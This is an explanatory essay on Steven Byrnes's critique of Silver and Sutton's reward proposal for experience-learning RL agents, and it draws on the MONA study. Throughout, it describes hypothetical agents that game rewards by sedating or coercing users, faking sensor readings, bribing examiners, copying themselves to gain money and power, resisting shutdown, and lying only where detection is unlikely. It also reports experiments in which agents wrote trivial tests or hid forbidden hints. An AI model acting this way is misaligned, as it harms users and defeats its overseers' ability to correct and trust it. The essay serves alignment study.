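# Steven Byrnes's reply to "Welcome to the Era of Experience": the unsolved problem of reward design

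## What did Silver and Sutton propose, and what does Byrnes dispute?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the results, and the program gradually comes to favour actions that scored well. In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicted that RL would soon produce agents with superhuman abilities, and sketched a way for users to steer them. Steven Byrnes's reply of 24 April, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argued that this method would fail and that nobody else had one that would work.

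Sutton has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a widely read 2019 essay arguing that AI advances mainly through large-scale computation and learning, and much less through human insight built into programs. Silver was his doctoral student, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reports that Silver joined the AI company DeepMind when it started in 2010 and was central to AlphaGo, its 2016 Go-playing program. Both men have since founded companies to build the kind of system they described. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through RL and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*.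 Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton's company, Oak Lab, as an attempt to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

Byrnes earned his doctorate in physics at Berkeley, worked from 2015 to 2021 at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory, and has worked on AI safety since, according to Doom Debates' *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. He says he focuses particularly on the brain's algorithms, and he thinks the brain runs a form of RL.

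Byrnes's 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton follows the same plan as an earlier post of his and makes much the same complaint. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, examined a design for brain-inspired AI by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. The design included an "Intrinsic Cost module", a fixed component that computes the machine's discomfort as a single number, which serves a role like that of pain and hunger in an animal. LeCun suggested that the module could make a machine empathetic, for instance by registering less discomfort when nearby humans were joyful. Byrnes objected that LeCun had described this only in a few sentence fragments, without code, and that the obvious ways to write the code would produce a machine with no real concern for people. He ended by urging LeCun to work on the problem.

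### How a reinforcement learning agent works

The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* defines an RL agent as one that acts in an environment, observes the environment's state and receives rewards, with the goal of accumulating as much reward as it can. The rewards come from a reward function, the part of the program that turns what happens into a number. For chess, it might return 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A programmer usually writes this function in code. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes (2026) stresses that the computer executes the code as written, whatever the programmer intended.

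Reward often arrives late. A chess player who blunders on move 12 may not lose until move 40, and an agent that waited for the final score would have trouble working out which move to blame. So most RL agents also learn a value function, a running estimate of how much reward lies ahead of each situation. A standard way to learn one is the temporal-difference method, which Sutton introduced in 1988. After each step the agent corrects its estimate as follows:

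V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the situation it has just reached, and r is the reward it received in between. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less, and α sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the agent valued its old situation at 4, then received a reward of 1 and reached a situation it values at 10, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. This experience implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for the old situation, which is 6 more than the agent's estimate, so the agent raises the estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 4.6. Over many such steps, the effect of a late reward spreads back to the earlier situations that tend to lead to it.

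An agent can also learn a model of the world, meaning a component that predicts what would follow from an action. That allows planning. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant choosing between recommending a local gym and recommending a health podcast: the model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would change after each, and even what the user would say next. To rank those predicted futures the agent has to use learned estimates such as the value function, because the reward function scores only events that have actually happened. (Part of Byrnes's argument turns on the gap between the two.)

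The last ingredient is continuous learning. A company typically trains a language model, then releases it with its internal settings fixed. The agents in this dispute keep learning for as long as they run. Byrnes also assumes this, and he argues in the comments under his post that most situations do not stay unfamiliar to such an agent for long, because the result of trying something new immediately updates it. He expects powerful AI to have more in common with MuZero than with a chatbot. MuZero is a 2019 DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned for itself.

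### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that language models learned from an enormous stock of human writing, but the part that can still improve a strong model is running out. They add that more human text would not include theorems nobody has proved. In their view, an agent that generates its own data by acting avoids both limits, and its data improves as the agent does.

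Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that in 2024 reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects each step.

They expect agents of this kind to differ from the language models of early 2025 in four ways:

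- They will live in long streams of experience, pursuing goals over months or years, where a chatbot handles one short conversation at a time.
- They will act on the world and observe it directly, through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through dialogue.
- Their rewards will come from the consequences of what they do.
- They will plan and reason in ways they have worked out from experience, which need not resemble human thought.

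Byrnes's dispute with Silver and Sutton is mostly about rewards. In the usual training of a chatbot, a human rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and think it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater doesn't appreciate. They want grounded rewards, which are measured from what happens afterwards, such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on global warming. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, rather than by reading the recipe and scoring it.

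AlphaProof's reward was easy to define because a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems excelled at closed problems with one precisely defined reward but never extended to open-ended problems, which have many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. They therefore need a way to turn a user's loosely stated wish into a numerical reward.

### The reward proposal

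One option is to have the agent maximise a single measurable signal. Silver and Sutton think this might be enough to produce broad intelligence, since achieving even a simple goal in a complicated world requires many skills. They had defended that hypothesis with colleagues in a 2021 paper, "Reward is enough". But they grant that this approach would not obviously produce an AI that users could steer "reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours", so they sketch an alternative and say that others may be possible.

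In the sketch, the reward function is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user asks for help learning Spanish, it might return their Spanish exam results. The user's feedback along the way, such as a satisfaction level, adjusts the network, changing which signals count and by how much. Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals as the lower-level goal. The appeal is that a little human feedback directs a lot of autonomous learning.

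They give no formulas. A reconstruction might look like this, with θ standing for the adjustable settings of the reward network R, π for the agent's way of behaving, hₜ for the record of its dealings with user and world up to time t, and F for the user's feedback:

Lower level: π_θ = the π that maximises E[ Σₜ γᵗ R_θ(hₜ) ]

Upper level: θ* = the θ that maximises E[ F ] when the agent behaves according to π_θ

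On this reading, F does not appear in the lower line. The agent pursues whatever R_θ currently rewards, so it pursues the user's satisfaction only to the extent that R_θ rewards it. The upper line also depends on the lower one, because an agent has to act under a setting of θ before anyone can learn whether that setting pleases the user.

A footnote in the essay offers a second description, in which human feedback is the agent's one overall objective and the network only helps the agent achieve it. Byrnes doubts that the two descriptions are equivalent, and he thinks an agent could exploit either. He pictures the two-level scheme as two big buttons on the wall, marked "good" and "bad", and a small learning system that uses the presses to set the weights on, say, a hundred measurements such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. He warns that he may have misread a vague passage.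 A neural network could combine signals in more complicated ways than a list of weights, but his picture keeps the two levels separate, which is the important part.

Silver had described the idea at more length on DeepMind's podcast earlier that month. He said the system might start with the user's resting heart rate as a target, then add anxiety if the user said that mattered too. The presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told only to minimise resting heart rate could succeed by reducing it to zero. Silver answered that human feedback would deal with such cases. If the overall goal was human well-being and the system could detect signals of distress and happiness, it would change its mix of targets once people became distressed. In the passage that Byrnes reproduces, Silver also said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and that an enormous amount of research remained.

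### The safety claims, and whether Byrnes describes them fairly

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents bring new risks. An agent that pursues goals over long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They set three possible benefits against these risks.

One benefit is adaptability. An agent that keeps learning can respond to broken hardware or a pandemic, and could also notice that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change course. Another is that people can correct a bad reward function step by step. Silver and Sutton use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and suggest that signs of human concern could modify the reward function before the paperclips use up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people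 set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system, and add that, as with human goal-setting, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". The last benefit is that testing in the real world takes time, as with trials of a new drug, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. That seems right for drugs, but much weaker for anything an agent can practise inside a computer, as AlphaProof did with its hundred million proofs.

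Byrnes opens his post by saying that certain "AI luminaries" regard making powerful agents obey or care about people as "straightforward", and believe they already have the outline of a solution. The first claim overstates what Silver and Sutton wrote. They call their scheme one approach that "may" work and say that further research is surely needed, and Silver's podcast remarks are more cautious.

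The second half is more accurate. Silver and Sutton do present a broad outline, and they never suggest that a central piece of it is missing. Their concession that alignment will not be perfect is also narrow, because it assumes an agent that is roughly right, with some errors left to fix. Byrnes expects an agent that doesn't care whether its users live or die and cooperates only as long as cooperating benefits it. Whether step-by-step correction could make the scheme work depends on which of those agents people would be correcting.

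### What is common ground

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton on more than the tone of his post suggests. He accepts that the most powerful future systems will be RL agents that learn mainly from experience, and that language models will not be central to them. He also agrees, with regret, that such agents will probably need long-term goals. In his 2026 FAQ, he excludes today's language models from his claim, so a well-behaved chatbot is not a counterexample to it. His reason is that these models still choose their words and actions mostly by imitating human-made data.

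Byrnes disputes that anyone knows how to give RL agents good motives. He calls this the technical alignment problem, which is the problem of what code to write and what training to use if you want an AI to try to do a particular thing, or to care about something for its own sake. He sets aside murky cases, such as when people's own wishes contradict each other, and focuses on clear-cut ones, such as an AI that is waiting for a good opportunity to murder its programmers. He says no one has a plan that gives strong reason to expect that we would avoid even the clear-cut cases.

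Byrnes works on the problem himself and guesses that a solution exists. One workable reward function would refute his claim that the problem is unsolved. He asks Silver to write down any candidate, preferably in pseudocode, so that others can look for ways it would fail.

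## Why does Byrnes expect these rewards to be gamed?

Byrnes expects the proposal to fail because of two faults that RL researchers already know from much weaker agents. One is specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. His example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* is Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. An agent that learned to maximise the game's score ignored the course and drove its boat in circles, on fire, collecting points, because the score was a bad measure of what the programmers wanted.

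The other fault is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent's learned values differ from the reward function in unfamiliar situations. The agent ranks its plans with its value function, which is corrected by reward only after the agent acts. The correction comes too late if, for example, the agent has already copied itself onto outside computers or rewritten its own reward function.

Byrnes's clearest example of misgeneralization comes from people. A highly addictive drug would produce a large reward in the brain, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicts. They act on their learned values rather than on the reward the drug would bring. Some people with an addiction go further and take disulfiram or naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward function to match their values. This seems admirable from the person's point of view, but similar behavior in an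 AI agent would make it much harder for the programmer who wrote its reward function to predict what the agent would end up trying to do.

### The fitness coach and the Spanish tutor

Silver and Sutton describe a fitness reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes argues that an agent could raise this reward by forcing the user to do cardio training forever, under threat of death, and by stopping anyone from switching it off or changing its goals. The agent could also attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep longer.

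The paint shaker produces a false reading, which a better sensor might catch. With forced training, the readings are accurate, and the user may even get fitter. A better sensor wouldn't help in that case, because the reward function leaves out everything else the user cares about.

Byrnes then supposes that the user wants help learning Spanish over the next five years, and the agent's reward is the user's exam results. The agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. It could also make modified copies of itself to earn or steal money around the world, which might pay for tutors, better successor AIs or laboratories that study language teaching. Money helps with almost any long-term goal, so the incentive to get it would remain even if the exam measured Spanish perfectly.

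Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the human feedback that Silver hoped would deal with such cases. If approval counts towards the reward, an agent can earn more by forcing people to approve. If signals of happiness and distress count, it can earn more by coercing or altering people so that they give the right signals. In all these scenarios, Byrnes is describing what the reward would motivate an agent to do if it had the power to coerce people.

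### Why adjusting the reward may not help

An invented fitness reward illustrates his reply to bi-level optimisation:

Reward = 0.5 × (steps / 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep / 8)

An honest coach gets the user to walk 9,000 steps and sleep 7 hours, which scores 0.45 + 0.44 = 0.89. An agent that ties the tracker to a shaking machine records 60,000 steps with the same sleep and scores 3.44. A programmer might cap each term at 1 so that extra steps earn nothing, but the cheating agent still scores higher. If the user notices the fake steps and moves all the weight to sleep, the agent can sedate them for 14 hours.

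| Reward function | Honest coaching | Best cheat described |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no cap | 0.89 | 3.44 (shaking machine) |
| Equal weights, each term capped at 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 (shaking machine) |
| All weight on sleep, no cap | 0.88 | 1.75 (sedation) |
| All weight on sleep, capped at 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 (sedation) |

Byrnes argues that choosing among reward functions doesn't help if every one of them leads to dangerous behaviour, even when a very sophisticated system uses the feedback to choose the weights. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit".

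In the invented example, Byrnes's premise holds for every choice of weights. An agent that shakes the tracker and sedates the user raises both readings above the honest coach's, to 60,000 steps and 14 hours of sleep. Any weighted sum of the two, capped or uncapped, is therefore higher for this agent than for the honest coach.

### Is every available reward function bad?

For the real proposal, Byrnes supports the premise with examples and with his challenge to write down something better. These don't prove it, and the network that Silver and Sutton describe could do much more than add up weighted readings. For example, it might learn that nobody takes 60,000 steps on a day when they sleep for 14 hours, and score that combination at zero.

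The agent could respond by slowing the machine to 10,000 steps a day and sedating the user for 8 hours. A healthy person would produce the same readings, so no function of steps and sleep alone can distinguish the two cases. The network would need other evidence, such as camera footage or the user's complaints, which Silver and Sutton's design allows. Each extra source makes a consistent fake harder to produce. Whether faking remains easier than honest coaching depends on how capable the agent is, and Byrnes has in mind agents that plan better than people.

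In a footnote, Byrnes accepts that a programmer can put a second learning algorithm inside the reward function, but he thinks an agent would still game it in a different way. If someone specifies what that algorithm learns from and what it tries to minimise, he offers to explain how an agent could game the result. This extends his challenge to learned reward functions, but doesn't prove that all of them can be gamed.

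Chatbots provide some evidence for Byrnes's view. Developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the chatbot to score well on it, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Byrnes recalls in the comments that without the penalty, the chatbot finds strange ways to score highly, such as printing one word over and over. So a learned reward function can contain errors that the chatbot learns to exploit. These tricks are useless rather than dangerous, though, and Byrnes's expectation that stronger agents would find competent ones is still a prediction.

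Byrnes also doubts that careful wording would help. The reward function is code, so nobody can write "support human well-being" and have the computer fill in the meaning. He also cites a 2016 essay, "Nearest unblocked strategy", which caricatures the attempt to patch a bad goal. Each time the programmer forbids one harmful way of making paperclips, the agent switches to a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. A language model can now read an English instruction and return a score, which weakens the point about code. But a language model is itself a learned system, so his footnote would apply to it.

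### Short-term rewards and DeepMind's MONA

Another possible solution is to make the reward short-term, for instance by asking the agent to improve the user's fitness over the next hour. Such an agent has little reason to gather resources for next year. Byrnes agrees that this might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main attraction of their agents.

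Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, looked for a middle course. They worked at DeepMind, as Silver then did, and the name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Where ordinary RL counts the reward an agent can expect later, MONA substitutes an overseer's approval:

Ordinary RL: maximise immediate reward + expected future reward

MONA: maximise immediate reward + approval of this action

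The overseer, which can be a person or another AI, estimates how useful each action will be in the future without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but training reinforces only those whose steps make sense to the overseer. The agent therefore has no incentive to use one step to set up a trick that earns reward in a later one.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, simple programming problems to solve in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass. A fixed copy of the model scored those tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote the program, and its reward depended mainly on the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise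 too good at such problems for training to improve it.

Under ordinary RL, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. (Byrnes's post describes the trick a little differently, as replacing the tests with code that always reports success.) The agent earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA used the same scoring at each step and produced an agent with lower measured reward but better results on the held-back tests. On the sorting problem, its program sorted the list. This difference between the methods is an average over ten runs of each. The researchers had built the task to make cheating easy to observe, so the result shows that such gaming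 can happen, but not how common it would be elsewhere.

A second experiment is more relevant to grounded rewards. The agent had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. An agent trained with ordinary RL hinted at nationality through the tone of its summaries, but one trained with MONA did not. The researchers then had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and the cheating returned when they based MONA's approval signal on how that decision turned out.

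Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good beforehand, not on its actual consequences. This is close to the "human prejudgement" that Silver and Sutton want to get rid of. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn anything like AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled experts during its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol but turned out to be brilliant.

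MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, add that goal misgeneralization may give an agent goals that differ from its reward, so it might pursue a long-term scheme that training never encouraged.

Byrnes considers MONA too limiting to produce the most powerful agents. A theorem in the MONA paper qualifies this view by showing that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better. How much better is an open question, and Byrnes doubts that MONA can produce agents that invent long-term plans no overseer would have recognised as good.

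### Could the two failures cancel out?

Byrnes also considers whether specification gaming and goal misgeneralization might distort an agent's motives in opposite directions, so that the agent ends up with good motives. People who avoid addictive drugs are a possible example, because their learned values stop them from exploiting their own reward.

In the comments, Byrnes imagines an agent that receives reward whenever a button on the wall is pressed. The agent may come to value the button press itself, and so refuse to short-circuit the wire behind the wall, much as a person might refuse cocaine. But it would still try to seize control of the button, so misgeneralization prevents only one of the two exploits. Byrnes thinks misgeneralization could in theory cancel out the flaws in a reward completely, but he considers this unlikely, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it.

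### Skade's objection

Simon Skade, who posts as Towards_Keeperhood, argued in the comments that Byrnes had focused on the wrong failure. He thought human feedback would fix the fitness and Spanish examples, although he granted that they might fit Silver and Sutton's vague description. He said AI researchers could reasonably reply that, while an agent's values are forming, it can't force people to approve of it without getting negative feedback. He thought the agent was more likely to learn a complicated stand-in for reward, which would have alien results in very unfamiliar situations. He did find a subtler kind of gaming plausible, in which an agent proposes a convincing solution to the alignment problem that it doesn't expect to work, because people would reward that more than an admission of failure.

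Byrnes answered that a good learner doesn't always follow its early lessons. A chess program soon learns that losing its queen is bad, but a strong one also learns to sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. He added that Skade's reasoning, applied to humans 100,000 years ago, would have failed to predict ice cream and video games. People invented these unlikely things because they strongly trigger inborn rewards.

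The chess analogy is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can try countless bad sacrifices without lasting consequences, while an agent that tries to coerce people and fails gives them a reason to correct it. The analogy is stronger for an agent that can use its model of the world to predict what coercion would lead to before trying it.

Byrnes also thinks that continuous learning usually corrects misgeneralization. If an agent wrongly expects a plan to be good, it carries out the plan, gets a disappointing reward and updates its values. He makes exceptions for irreversible acts, such as the agent editing the reward function or copying itself, and for situations the agent deliberately avoids, since it never gets the experience that would change its mind. These exceptions include some of the most dangerous things a powerful agent could do, so Skade's concern is still a serious one.

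Skade replied that on some important questions, the agent never receives a reward that corrects it. A person might decide to value all sentient minds, or only flesh-and-blood humans, and he thinks their inborn reward would be the same either way. Many goals can fit the same history of reward, and the differences may matter only when the agent becomes far more intelligent. Byrnes thinks human social instincts can respond to beliefs of this kind, but he mostly set the issue aside. His post was about agents that scheme and then take over violently, and he argued that Silver and Sutton's proposal would not prevent even that.

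Byrnes and Skade agree that no reward function for judging an AI's behaviour would stay reliable all the way to superintelligence, but they disagree about what is most likely to go wrong first. Byrnes expects an agent that becomes very good at getting whatever its reward function rewards, while Skade expects one whose goals fit the reward it has received so far but later lead it to act in ways nobody intended.

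## What would make a trained agent care about people?

An agent that cared about its users would have a reason not to threaten or sedate them, even if doing so would earn more reward. Byrnes doesn't expect an agent to care about people unless someone writes a reward function that makes it care.

### Why indifference is the default

Byrnes gives the example of a man named Ahmed standing in a queue. An agent that watches him can learn that he wants ice cream, that queuing gets it for him in a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give the agent no wish to join the queue unless it already likes ice cream, and no wish to help Ahmed get his. Most people would react differently, because they have an inborn drive to fit in and follow norms, and they feel it more strongly if they admire Ahmed.

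Understanding people better wouldn't by itself make an agent care about them. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking in order to kill them. A history of cooperation wouldn't be enough either. If cooperating benefits an agent in 95% of situations, a capable agent can learn to cooperate in those and do something else in the other 5%. Byrnes calls such an agent a "sociopath", his shorthand for having no intrinsic concern for people.

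The Ahmed example shows that knowing about people isn't enough to make an agent care about them, but reward might still make it care by accident. Byrnes thinks RL agents tend to want whatever has regularly come just before reward, so an agent rewarded when its user is happy might come to value that happiness. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he argues that this would still go wrong because RL and planning algorithms search for whatever actions best achieve an objective. The agent might drug the user by force to keep them happy.

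### Why chatbots may be a poor guide

Byrnes exempts today's language models because they mostly imitate people, and most people are not ruthless. In the same post, he says an AI can do impressive things either by searching for actions that achieve its goals or by imitating skilled humans.

The imitation comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a human text. If the next letter is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. Byrnes argues that nothing similar happens in a person or an RL agent. Someone watching a skateboarder learns to predict sights and sounds, but skateboarding requires commands to the muscles, and no simple rule converts those predictions into commands. People imitate because they want to, and they are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does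 it and less likely if someone they despise does.

In December 2025, Byrnes called for more research in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. One commenter argued that he gives pretraining too much credit, and that RL is mostly responsible for making chatbots well behaved, because it selects among the possible behaviours that pretraining supplies. The commenter added that RL selects behaviour directly, with any goals only weakly implied.

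If the commenter is right, chatbots are evidence that RL can select decent behaviour that a model has already learned from human text. This is somewhat reassuring about agents built on language models, but much less so about an agent that learns mainly from its own experience, which would have few human behaviours to select from.

Byrnes doubts that imitation can take an AI all the way to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would develop new sciences as humanity did. He thinks they would have to keep retraining on their own ideas, using some test to choose which ones. Over the centuries, the models would reflect that test more and the original human text less.

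A commenter under the February post replied that developers could keep training the models' character throughout, and that the models could judge new ideas by the values they already had. The commenter thought this was more than 50% likely to produce "nice AIs", but was less sure about superintelligence. Nobody has run such an experiment, so both views are forecasts.

Byrnes said he would "definitely" feel confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from scratch by RL on tasks with checkable answers, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably feel the same if heavy RL made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language and the model still wasn't ruthless. He added that feeling confused is weaker than changing his mind.

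### Lying and getting caught lying

A programmer who wants an honest agent might give it negative reward for lying. Byrnes points out that this is the same as negative reward for getting caught lying, because the penalty applies only when something detects the lie.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent gains 1 point for each lie and loses 10 points if the lie is detected. If p is the chance of detection, the average reward for a lie is 1 − 10p. A clumsy lie with a 50% chance of detection averages −4, while a careful one with a 2% chance averages +0.8, so training discourages clumsy lies and encourages careful ones. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the careful lie's average to −1, but a lie with less than a 1% chance of detection still has a positive average reward.

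Byrnes develops the argument in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. The term covers almost every reward function in the research literature, including those used to train chatbots. He argues that such rewards will eventually lead to scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something catastrophic. His main example is again an agent that secretly copies itself to gather money and power.

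Developers could set traps by offering the agent fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes thinks traps are a useful check but a poor way to change what an agent wants. A prisoner who is repeatedly caught escaping learns which attempts fail, but he still wants to escape and will leave if a riot opens the gates. Byrnes also doubts that an agent would settle on "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". RL agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

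Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA, objected in the comments that training rewards an agent only for results within a limited period. The agent should therefore be drawn to sneaky power-seeking only if it brings reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that people's plans don't have such a limit, giving the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

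Shah also thought Byrnes was treating the misbehaving AI as perfect and its AI supervisors as flawed. He argued that the supervisors need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes revised his post to grant that such supervisors might keep an agent from going too far down this path, but he still expected the agent to want to escape if it were sure of succeeding. He compared the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and so would like to go to space. It's easy to keep the child from going, but keeping the child from wanting to go would mean never letting them climb anything.

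The analogy makes it plausible that small undetected offences could grow into a desire for world takeover, but the post includes no experiment in which this happens. Byrnes says his basic argument isn't airtight, because RL often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward.

### Could an agent doubt its own reward?

Some researchers have tried to make the agent uncertain about what its designer wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. If the designer of a fitness coach never considered sedatives, a high score for sedated sleep is weak evidence of what the designer wanted, and a cautious agent would avoid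 sedating the user.

One commenter under Byrnes's post on scheming proposed making an agent cautious by subtracting five standard deviations from each plan's estimated value. A familiar plan worth 10, with a standard deviation of 1, would then score 5. A strange plan worth 50, with a standard deviation of 20, would score −50, and the agent would look for a safe way to learn more before trying it. The rule depends on the agent judging its own uncertainty well, which is hardest in unfamiliar situations.

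When asked about cooperative inverse RL, Byrnes gave what he called a "hot take". If an agent builds its own model of the world, the parts of that model aren't labeled, so a programmer can't easily point to the part that represents a human or a human's wishes. An agent that has learned all it can about those wishes may also have no further reason to defer to people. Byrnes worries that the method wouldn't work with the most powerful learning algorithms, and he isn't confident that copying one person's current wishes would make a superintelligence safe.

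### A reward that depends on thoughts

Byrnes thinks the human brain avoids part of the problem because some of its rewards depend on what a person is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, a "starter pack" published alongside his December appeal, he uses the example of a spider. Evolution could build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that a person merely believes is nearby. If only seeing the spider caused a negative reward, people would learn to avoid that reward by closing their eyes.

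To prevent this, he proposes that the brain has a second learning system that feeds into the reward. This second system learns from visible spiders and then responds to similar thoughts, so just thinking about the hidden spider is unpleasant. The main RL system therefore keeps receiving a real penalty and never learns that hidden spiders are harmless.

He proposes a similar mechanism for compassion:

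1. Hard-wired circuits respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a touch.
2. While they are responding, a predictor learns which patterns in the brain go with a person being present.
3. When nobody is present, the predictor stops learning but keeps running, so it can still respond to thoughts about people.
4. Its output helps to produce the reward.

Byrnes calls the result Sympathy Reward. A person feels bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Without the pause in step 3, the predictor would learn from the friend's absence that thoughts of the friend don't signal a real person, and the sympathy would fade.

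Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for the pleasure of being liked or admired. People can get a little of it by imagining how they would look to their friends, and he guesses that some do this 10,000 times a day. As a result, they feel proud of behaving well even when nobody is watching. Approval Reward also makes people want to impress others, which can lead to planning and deception, so an AI with a copy of it would not necessarily be honest.

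Thought-based rewards are not automatically safe either. Byrnes thinks one of them, curiosity, makes alignment harder. A commenter on his scheming post raised the more general problem that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it might learn to fool an outside judge. Byrnes partly agreed. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes says this kind of training deserves its bad reputation, but he defends some uses of it.

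Developers could also lose a way of checking their models. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends research in this area but describes a common fear that training on model internals would be fragile and would spoil the tools used to look for scheming. A thought-based reward would therefore have to work well enough to make up for weaker inspection.

### How closely should values follow the reward?

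Byrnes describes RL as sculpting an agent's desires to fit its reward function. Too much sculpting leads to specification gaming. Too little leaves the agent with desires that depend on the order in which it happened to learn things, and it may extend them to new situations in ways nobody intended. He thinks stopping the process at a fixed time is too crude, so he is interested in pausing only some updates, as in his account of compassion.

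Byrnes imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. He would never meet the aliens, and nobody would ever know what he had done. He wouldn't press it, because he finds it unpleasant to think about the aliens' suffering. An AI with a behaviourist reward, which doesn't depend on the AI's thoughts, would get no such penalty for a harm that nobody detected. Byrnes says he has no elegant way to choose between letting the reward sculpt an AI's desires too much and too little.

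Much of this is hypothesis. Byrnes says his account of social instincts needs far more work, especially maps of the brain's wiring and other experimental data. Neuroscientists disagree even about whether the brain runs on RL, and he thinks much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define the term. Byrnes challenged Silver to write down a reward function in pseudocode, and the proposals don't yet meet that challenge because they are still in English.

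### Do humans prove that a solution exists?

Byrnes's main reason for optimism is that some people, including very intelligent and ambitious ones, seem to have good values. He also thinks inborn drives affect adult personality fairly predictably across a range of ordinary upbringings, which suggests that good values don't require a perfectly arranged childhood.

In the comments under his February post, Byrnes called the human example "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof". Human niceness might depend on having a human body, living in a human community and growing up at human speed, and he thinks reproducing these conditions for an AI isn't practical.

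Another commenter pointed to humanity's long record of cruelty. Byrnes replied with the example of an elderly woman who is alone with her dying daughter and knows that nobody will ever learn what she does. He predicted that more than 90% of women in that situation would comfort the daughter. The commenter accepted that such concern is real but thought it weak compared with other incentives, and noted that a parent's care for a child is an especially favourable case. Byrnes agreed that even an AI with some real concern could be cruel to humans.

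So the human example is evidence only that a reward function can produce real concern for some people, in creatures of roughly equal power. A superintelligence would need to extend that concern to beings much weaker than itself and built very differently. Byrnes warns that an AI might feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

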